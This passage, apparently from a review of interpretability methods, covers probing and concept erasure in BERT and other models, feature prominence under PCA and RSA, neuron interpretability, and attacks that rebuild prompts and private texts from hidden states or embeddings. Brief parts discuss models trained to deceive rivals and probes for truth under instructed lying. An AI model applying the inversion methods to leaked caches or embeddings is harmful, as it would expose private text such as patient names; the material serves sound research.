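Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can decode but the model doesn't use. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with importance. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, because with six properties a correlation would have to be almost 0.9 to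 be statistically significant. But nobody could have predicted the second-to-last column from the probe's scores.

An edit to the last layer tests only the steps that come after it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and edited earlier layers instead, removing information about phrase boundaries from the middle layers did lower accuracy. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and retain them in later layers without using them.

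The errors can also show how a model uses a property. With the word hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". It seems to need this information mostly to predict that a grammatical word belongs in the gap.

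### Why nullspace projection is a blunt tool

Removing grammatical relations from BERT's representations took away 738 of their 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. The fall to 7.1% is therefore poor evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations had also removed other information.

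In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found a problem that the random control cannot detect. Suppose a vector's first number represents a person's profession and its second represents gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first number alone. If profession and gender are correlated in the data, a probe for gender will probably put some weight on both numbers, so its direction might be (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out that direction turns (1, 3) into (−0.8, 0.6) and (1, −3) into (2.08, −1.56). The two people had the same profession, but the classifier now assigns them different ones. Its accuracy falls, and a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that it had been using gender.

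Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can pick up such a slant even when the gender number alone would give perfect accuracy. They then trained classifiers that did not use a given concept and applied nullspace projection to them. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data, enough rounds of projection reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. Removing random directions would not have had the same effect, because they do not single out features correlated with the concept.

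Nullspace projection can also remove too little. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds of it on BERT to erase part-of-speech information. This removed 360 dimensions, but a linear probe could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one.

### Erasing a property with a smaller edit

Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when at least two classes have different average vectors. This is because a linear score averaged over a class equals the score of the class's average vector. If fever notes and no-fever notes have the same average vector, any weighted sum of the vector's entries has the same average for both groups.

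Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions correlated with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result, which is the part of the vector that a linear model could use to predict the property. The formula does not require training a probe or repeating the removal.

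The guarantee covers only linear readers. In the previous section's example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) meant fever, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) meant no fever. Both groups already average (0, 0), so LEACE would leave all four vectors unchanged, and a small neural network could still read fever from them perfectly.

When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT, LEACE erased the part of speech by removing 17 dimensions instead of 360. Erasing it at any single layer up to layer 8 only mildly affected word prediction, and the largest drop came at layer 11. Linear probes read the part of speech best in earlier layers, so the layer where a property is easiest to read may not be where it matters most. With nullspace projection, the largest drop came at layer 6, but Belrose and colleagues doubt that this drop reflects parts of speech at all, because the method removed so much else. Elazar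 and colleagues had also found the largest drop at layer 11 after subtracting the effect of random removal, which makes the result more credible.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the original test for three of the six properties, using both LEACE and mean projection. For each class, mean projection subtracts the average vector of all the other classes from the class's own average and projects out the resulting direction, so it removes 12 directions for the 12 parts of speech. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT still got right after these edits, compared with 94.1% before any edit.

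| What the edit removed | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 types | Part of speech, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, by nullspace projection | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

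With nullspace projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the test could not show that BERT used those two. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal always did more damage, and random removal did hardly any. Giving the correct labels back after mean projection or LEACE raised accuracy to almost 97% for all three properties. After nullspace projection, accuracy with the labels given back reached only 87.1% for grammatical relations and 92.2% for the 45 parts of speech.

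The more careful edits also change which property looks most important. In the original study, removing grammatical relations had the largest effect, a drop of 87 points. With LEACE, the drop is about 7 points, compared with 23 for the 45 parts of speech. Most of the original drop must have come from other damage done by the edit. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run on one model, but gaps of this size are unlikely to be noise.

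### Later layers can restore what an edit removes

A property erased at one layer can reappear in later layers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent after one block of a network. A new linear probe then explained none of the variation in this measure, down from 90% before the erasure. After the next attention step, a probe explained 91%, almost exactly as much as without the erasure. The information had survived in a form that a linear probe could not decode, and the network made it linearly decodable again. When a network can recover a property in this way, an unchanged output after erasure does not show that the property is unimportant.

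Belrose and colleagues tried to prevent this by applying LEACE at every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. Scrubbing parts of speech from Meta's LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They take this as strong evidence that language models rely on parts of speech. But for Pythia 12B, an open language model, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only parts of speech should do better than that, so even this method probably removes other information when applied at every layer.

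### The refitting objection

Many researchers still delete only the direction that their probe found. They take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the representation usually still encodes the property after the deletion.

In Jiang's example, a model stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first number, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the edited vectors reads y from the second number without loss. Although the vector still contains y, the model's output collapses if its next layer reads the first number. If that layer reads the second number, the output does not change.

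To see whether real networks behave like this, Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five designs on three tasks. One was parity, where the network reads zeros and ones and reports after each whether the number of ones so far is odd. The other two were counting open brackets and tracking the order of three objects as they changed places. Jiang fitted a probe for the correct answer, deleted the probe's direction and fitted a new probe at the same layer. In a transformer, the probes for open brackets scored 100% before and after the deletion. For parity in Mamba, a design that updates a running state instead of using attention, the score went from 98.7% to 98.8%. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe scored within two percentage points of the old one.

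Deleting the probe's direction affected the networks' own accuracy very differently from task to task. On brackets, the transformer lost almost a third of its accuracy, while on parity and the ordering task the loss was never more than 4.9% (though an appendix lists 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks). The usual interpretation of the small losses would be that the networks did not depend on the answers that the probes had found.

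Jiang then used nullspace projection to delete up to 100 of 128 directions, one after another. The same test on two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, deleted up to 256 of 768. The losses below are shares of the model's accuracy above chance, averaged over four training runs.

| Model and task | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss from random deletion |
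|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, parity | 96 | 65.6% (50%) | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Small Mamba-2, parity | 66 | 51.7% (50%) | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Small transformer, ordering | 96 | 19.4% (16.7%) | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Small transformer, brackets | 100 | 31.4% (9.1%) | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 | 53.8% (50%) | 71.3% | 2.4% |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 | 63.5% (50%) | 88.6% | 1.3% |

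So most of the task depended on information that had looked unimportant. The full deletion is hard to interpret on the bracket task, since deleting 100 random directions also does great damage. But with only 32 directions deleted, the transformer lost 83%, compared with 4% for random ones.

These results refute the earlier reading of the small losses, but they are less surprising than they look because the property in each test was the answer that the network had to give. For parity and ordering, Jiang mostly erased it at the last layer, where little remains except the output step, and a network that has lost the answer there can hardly produce it. The erasure was also often incomplete, and for the pretrained models only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within the limit. By contrast, after Jiang deleted 23 directions from one small Mamba network, a new probe for parity scored 51.4%, yet the network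 still solved the task as well as before, so it must have kept the answer in a form that no linear probe could read.

The objection also seems to me to bear much more heavily on small losses than on large ones.

In the example of (y, y), a model whose output collapses was reading the first copy, so it used the property even though the other copy would have sufficed. A loss well above that from random directions is therefore evidence of use, provided that the direction carries nothing else important. A small loss shows only that the model did not depend on that one direction. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) had already found this kind of redundancy in question-answering models. Standard probes suggested that the models did not use sentence structure, but probes trained with parts of the vector randomly switched off, which forces them to find several copies,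 revealed that the models did use it.

A probe can also give weight to parts of a vector that hardly affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma 2 9B when the model was told to answer falsely. They split the hidden state into thousands of features and made two ranked lists, one by weight in the probe and one by effect on the choice between "True" and "False". Only 11 to 14% of the top features ranked high on both lists. Over five runs, removing these shared features flipped 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random ones.

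### What a sound test needs

Jiang's remedy for the refitting problem is easy to apply. A new probe is trained on the edited vectors after every edit, and if it succeeds, a small loss in performance is not treated as evidence for any conclusion. The Mamba network that still solved parity is a reason to try a nonlinear probe as well, and the astronomy model is a reason to repeat the check at later layers. The comparison with random directions should use the same number of directions as the edit.

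The probe's labels need as much care as the edit. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to tell a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot separate them. On conversations with rivals, such a probe ranked almost every case the wrong way round. Erasing its direction could therefore remove the answer the model is supposed to give and leave the true bit in place.

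Even a perfect edit may leave a property predictable from other information. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Knowing which verb comes next then means knowing its number, so removing every trace of number would also remove the verb. They propose judging an edit as if verb and number varied independently, and testing whether the deleted part of the vector holds all the information about number and the rest keeps everything else.

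Researchers can avoid some of these problems by swapping a property's value instead of deleting it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared both approaches on BERT's choice between verb forms such as "lock" and "locks". They used separately trained probes to score, from 0 to 1, how completely each edit changed the subject's grammatical number. Nullspace projection, which deletes the property, scored 0.33. A method that uses the same kind of probes to turn singular into plural scored 1.00 and did only slightly more damage to other information. After the swap, BERT chose the wrong verb form almost every time. Part of the gap may be due to the scoring, because the probes were trained on ordinary sentences, whose subjects are always singular or plural. But deletion also gives the model a vector unlike any it normally computes, so its response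 is harder to interpret than its response to a swapped value.

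## Are the most prominent features in a representation the most important ones?

Probing and erasure can test only properties that a researcher has already thought of. Principal component analysis and representational similarity analysis can reveal others, because they describe how the vectors for many inputs are laid out without requiring the researcher to choose a property first. But both are most sensitive to the properties that make the vectors differ most, and experiments on small networks show that a network can depend just as much on a property that makes them differ very little.

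### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors spreads out most. Researchers run many inputs through a network, collect the vectors x and compute their average μ. For any direction v of length one, the spread is

variance along v = average of ((x − μ) · v)²

The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance of any direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first two or three components, plot each input as a point and look for clusters.

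Suppose a network represents each medical note with two numbers. The first is 3 for notes from the surgical ward and −3 for all others, and the second is 1 for fever and −1 for no fever. If the four combinations are equally common, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second has a variance of 1. The first principal component is therefore the ward number, which accounts for 90% of the total variance. A plot of the notes along that component shows two tight clusters, one for surgical notes and one for all others, with the fever and no-fever notes on top of each other in both.

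### Representational similarity analysis

PCA describes one network at a time. Comparing two networks is harder because the individual numbers in their vectors don't correspond. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing the distances between inputs within each network. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes three steps. Researchers first record how a system represents a set of inputs. They then make a table of the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs, often measured as one minus the correlation between their vectors. Finally, they make the same kind of table from a second source, which can be a brain region, another network or a person's similarity ratings, and correlate the two tables.

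In the example, the straight-line distance between two notes is 2 if they differ only in fever, 6 if they differ only in ward and about 6.3 if they differ in both. Suppose a second network represents only the ward and a third represents only fever, with the same numbers as before. Given many notes of each kind, the first network's table correlates at about 0.96 with the ward-only network's table and 0.22 with the fever-only network's. A researcher who saw only these correlations would probably conclude that the first network does little except detect the ward.

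That conclusion assumes, as PCA and RSA do, that variance is a good proxy for importance. This assumption can fail because a later layer can amplify a tiny difference, as the toy network in the earlier sections shows.

### One easy feature and one hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether the most prominent features are the most important, using networks trained on a task they designed. Each input was a list of zeros and ones, and the network had to give two yes-or-no answers about it. The easy answer was the value of one entry. The hard answer was whether the number of ones among four other entries was odd, which no weighted sum of the entries can determine. The two answers were statistically independent, and the network learned to give both perfectly on new lists.

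The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, just before the output. As with the encoding probe for speech networks, they measured how much of the variance in the layer's vectors each feature explained. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only around 5%. The variance explained by the easy feature also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard one.

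A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still got the easy answer right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components. When the task had more easy features, the hard one moved into even later components.

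The network used the hard feature despite its small share of the variance. The researchers took the difference between the predicted vectors for "yes" and "no" and added or subtracted multiples of it. This could flip every hard answer without changing the easy ones, and vice versa. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller edit because their two groups of vectors were closer together.

RSA was also misleading. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Even networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look especially similar to each other. In a test with several features per network, networks trained on hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs, even though the easy-feature networks could not have solved the hard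 tasks. Switching from straight-line to cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results, so the nearest-neighbour comparisons used in search may have the same problem.

### Two causes

Networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the representation. The easy feature was available even before training, when a linear probe could decode it with at least 98% accuracy. To test how much the order mattered, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until they had learned it, and only then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap in explained variance, but the easy feature still explained more.

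The other reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, each leaving different intermediate features in the representation. The simplest case is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs X and Y is true. One network might compute "X or Y" and "X and Y" and subtract the second from the first. Another might compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X" and add them.

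| X, Y | XOR | First network's vector | Second network's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The first network gives the two middle rows the same vector, while the second does so for the top and bottom rows. Each loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function can convert either set of vectors into the other. If all four inputs are equally common, the distance tables of the two networks have a correlation of only about 0.14, although both networks compute XOR. The value of XOR also explains just a third of the variance in each network, even though neither represents anything unnecessary for computing it. The representations of an easy feature don't differ in this way, since all the natural ones are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

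To allow for this, the researchers counted the variance explained by all 16 possible patterns of the four hard inputs, which captures any function of those inputs. When the network had learned both features together, the gap remained large. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance. So neither cause is enough by itself. However, the second measure tends to favor the hard feature. In an untrained network, the patterns already explain more variance than the easy feature does, so some of the variance counted may reflect information about the inputs that the network never uses.

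How prominent a feature becomes also depends on other incidental factors. Features present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, and in transformers, the features that had to be output first explained more variance. The easy feature is not always the most prominent. Networks that classified images by colour, texture and shape learned colour fastest, but one widely used design, the ResNet, represented shape most strongly. The simple networks also represented the hard feature slightly more strongly when trained with one common method and a moderate amount of dropout.

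All of these networks were small and trained on artificial tasks. The results refute the assumption as a general rule, but they don't show how large the bias is in a language model.

### Computing on encrypted data

A linear probe could read the hard feature in these networks if someone thought to look for it. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, to show that this is not guaranteed.

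A much simplified version can add two numbers. The owner of the data wants the sum of 3 and 5, and hides them by adding a secret random number to each, 71 and 88, and keeping only the last two digits. The computer receives 74 and 93, adds them in the same way and returns 67. The owner adds the secret numbers in the same way to get 59, then subtracts this from 67 to get 8. The computer added correctly, but each number it handled was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. Real schemes also support multiplication, so they can run any calculation made of additions and multiplications.

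The intercepted message in the first section was also unreadable without the key, but someone had to decrypt it before using it. Here the system uses the information at every step without decrypting it. PCA would find no meaningful structure in the system's internal states, and an ordinary probe would fail, even though the system's behaviour would depend completely on the information.

This proves that such a system is possible, but it is not evidence that training produces anything like it. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may push trained networks and brains towards simpler formats.

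### What such analyses can still establish

Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should give up on analysing representations. The easy feature did affect the network's behaviour, and the network trained on both features looked like the easy-only network because the two shared a computation. A researcher would have understood part of the network correctly, but could easily have mistaken that part for the whole.

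A feature's share of the variance also helps predict what a later learner will pick up from the representation, even if it's a poor guide to what the original network uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When those predictions were reliable, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature.

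Ignoring variance would not solve the problem. The last hidden layer had 64 numbers but fed only two outputs, so at most two directions could affect the answers, and much of the remaining variation was noise. The edits described in the previous section do not fully solve it either, because researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to edit. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the features found so far account for all of it. This check would have worked at once in their own network, since no edit to the easy feature changes the hard answers, but a language model's behaviour is far too varied for such a simple check.

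### Do single neurons have one job?

The same bias appeared in individual units of the last hidden layer. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even in those that carried information about the hard feature, the easy feature usually explained more of the activity. Labelling each unit by its strongest signal would have missed the hard feature almost everywhere.

In a transformer language model, a neuron is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, and gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's internal vectors into cleaner features. But sparse autoencoders are trained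 to reconstruct those vectors with as little squared error as possible, so they favour features with high variance.

Several reports from 2026 take a much more favourable view of neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how one counts weak activations. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

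The companion paper gives some grounds for concentrating on strong activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) deleted the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model and raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest did (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons. A small rise in average error could also hide a large loss on rare, difficult cases. In the experiments on easy and hard features, the hard feature disappeared first when the researchers simplified the representation.

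In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. A neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so the activation can change only the vector's size and sign. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron was active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it added "John".

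These results don't contradict the finding about easy and hard features, because the studies measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of a unit's activity, over all inputs, each of two known features explained. Cammarata asked whether the inputs that activate a neuron have a common theme, and Shone and Dunlap asked what a neuron adds at one moment. A neuron can have one obvious function and still vary slightly with something else, and a later layer can combine many such slight variations into a reliable signal. The 2026 results count against assuming that language-model neurons are usually as mixed as the units in that small network, but they don't show that a list of every neuron's main function would include everything the model uses. To test that, researchers would have to choose a property that a language model uses but that is hard for the model to compute,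 and measure how much of each neuron's activity it explains.

In a second report, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same Anthropic researchers (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Those classifiers benefit from the labels, and some can also use weak signals from many neurons at once.

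## Can the original input be rebuilt from its representation?

A probe tests for one property at a time, so it can't show what else a representation holds. Rebuilding the whole input is a more demanding test, because an exact copy of a text has all its properties, including those no researcher thought to look for. How much of the input can be recovered depends on which vectors are available. A fairly simple search recovers a prompt exactly from a language model's hidden states for every token. The best-known attack on a single embedding recovers many short texts word for word but loses the details of longer ones.

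### Why two prompts almost never share a state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, a decoder-only transformer, which reads text from left to right and predicts the next token, gives every prompt up to its maximum length a different hidden state at the last token. The result holds if the model's weights start out random and are then adjusted by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, for any fixed number of steps.

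This is not obvious, because parts of a transformer merge different vectors. One common normalisation step subtracts the average of a vector's numbers, so adding 5 to every number beforehand does not change the result. This does not contradict the proof, which concerns only the vectors that actual prompts produce. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, whereas the weights can vary continuously.

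The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here r is the last-token state, so the prompts collide exactly where h is zero. The operations in a transformer, such as multiplication, the exponentials in attention and smooth activation functions, are real-analytic, which means that a power series gives their exact value near any point. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a line has no area.

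To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues needed only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, the weights can pass the last token's vector through. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. The probability that randomly drawn weights make these two prompts collide is therefore zero. Because there are finitely many pairs, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

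For example, if a network had a single weight w and the two prompts had the states w and w², the states would be equal only at w = 0 and w = 1. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range will almost surely be neither.

Training could still cause a collision by moving many different starting weights to the same place. Suppose the loss in this example were (w − 1)²/2. With a step size of 1, one step of gradient descent would take every starting weight to 1, where the prompts collide. With a step size of 0.5, the weight moves only halfway to 1, so it ends up there only if it started there. Nikolaou and colleagues assume step sizes below 1 and prove that, for a transformer with the usual loss, a step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a set that has no volume.

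The guarantee fails if someone deliberately creates a collision, for instance by giving two tokens identical vectors. It also assumes unlimited numerical precision, which no computer has, and it sets no minimum distance between states.

### How much rounding the states tolerate

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code through several language models and compared about five billion pairs of last-token states. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared up to 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Even this test covers only a tiny share of all possible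 prompts.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out how much rounding such distances allow. If the closest two states in a set are a distance m apart, any disturbance smaller than m/2 leaves all of them distinct. Rounding each of a vector's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ moves the vector by at most √d · δ/2, so rounding is safe whenever

δ < m / √d

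In the toy network from the first section, the vectors for fever and no fever, (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001), are 0.002 apart, so δ must be below about 0.0014. Rounding to three decimals therefore keeps them distinct, but rounding to two turns both into (1, 0).

When von Strauss rounded the states of real models to 8 bits per number, no two test prompts collided. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the collisions were concentrated in the deeper layers. The 4-bit method was crude, since it allowed about 16 evenly spaced values and set the spacing by the largest number in the layer. If that number was 100, everything between −6.7 and 6.7 became 0. A finer method would probably cause fewer collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the models' weights instead of the states.

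von Strauss also found that, among the hardest pairs to separate, the distance per differing token shrinks as prompts get longer. Part of this is probably arithmetic. The pairs were random, and two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so dividing by the number of differing tokens gives a smaller figure for longer texts even if the distance between their states stays the same. Relative to the size of the states, the smallest distances were fairly stable across prompt lengths.

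### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, the prompt is "ab", and an attacker has the states at both positions. The attacker runs the model on a, b and c separately and finds that only a produces the first state. The attacker then tries aa, ab and ac, and only ab produces the second. This takes at most six attempts, while trying every two-token prompt could take nine.

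SIPIT's advantage over trying every possible prompt grows quickly with prompt length. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, like that of Llama 3.1, there are about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token prompts, but SIPIT needs at most 2.6 million attempts. It usually needs far fewer because it uses the model's gradients to decide which candidates to try first.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly. It took 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. About a tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text being plausible. SIPIT also made no errors on 10-token prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, even with their weights rounded to 4 bits.

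SIPIT requires the model and the states at every position in one layer. An attacker might get those states from a leaked cache. In principle, the state at the last position is also enough to identify the prompt, but an attacker with only that state would have to test whole prompts instead of single tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

They also conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true of unrounded states, but only in the weakest of the four senses in the first section, which is that different inputs get different vectors. The theorem holds even if two states differ by only 0.001 and no practical probe can detect the difference.

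### Rebuilding a text from one embedding

A search database often holds only one embedding per text, so a thief can't check the first token before moving on to the second. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, developed an attack for this situation, called Vec2Text. It assumes that the attacker can embed any text with the same model φ and compare the result with the stolen embedding e. The goal is to find

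x̂ = the text x with the highest cos(φ(x), e)

The attacker can't try every possible text, so they train two networks on millions of example passages. The first generates a guess at the text from its embedding. The second corrects the guess, using its words, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The attacker then embeds the corrected text, passes it back to the second network and repeats.

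One test sentence was about the painter Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong date (11 August 1974) and town (Erlangen), and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target. The second guess had the right year but the wrong day and town, and its similarity was 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. The last corrections therefore depended on very small differences between embeddings, which matter little in an ordinary similarity search.

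The attack depended on embedding each guess. When it kept one guess at a time, it recovered 52.0% of 32-token texts exactly after 50 rounds. A version that corrected its guesses without embedding them recovered only 4.2%. Starting from random tokens worked almost as well as starting from the first network's guess.

In each round, the full attack keeps the several candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target. Word overlap in the table is the token F1 score, which ignores word order and combines the share of guessed tokens that are right with the share of original tokens that the guess contains.

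| Embedding model | Average length | Exact, first guess | Exact, full attack | Word overlap, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, an open model | 32 tokens | 0% | 92.0% | 99% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 tokens | 0% | 60.9% | 96% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% | 84% |

The best and worst results, 92% and 8%, come from different embedding models, so input length explains only part of the gap. With the same OpenAI model, the exact-match rate still fell from 60.9% to 8.0% as inputs got longer.

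Morris and colleagues also tried to reconstruct clinical notes, cut to 32 tokens, from their embeddings. Other researchers had already replaced the patients' names in these notes with invented ones. The attack reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of full names, up from 11% on its first guess. It did best on general words such as "arrived" and "transferred" and worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic". Even a wrong name could be close enough to identify a patient, as when the attack turned "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson".

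### What disappears first in longer texts

Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated these tests in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), using the attack networks that Morris and colleagues had released. They got almost the same exact-match rates for 32-token texts on GTR-base (94.0%) and 81-token texts on ada-002 (8.1%). On other text collections, their scores were often lower than the originals. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, from 0 to 100, so it depends on word order, unlike word overlap.

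| Texts | Average tokens | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, 2025 | Word overlap, 2023 | Word overlap, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Web passages | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| Wikipedia passages | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 72.7% | 53.0% |
| News articles | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 51.5% | 36.4% |

As texts get longer, the attack first stops producing exact copies. At around 70 to 80 tokens, it still recovers most of the words, but often in the wrong order or in different phrases. At 128 tokens, it also misses many of the words. The remaining overlap for news articles overstates how much the attack recovered from the embedding, since the uncorrected first guess already scored 28.0% and every English text contains words such as "the".

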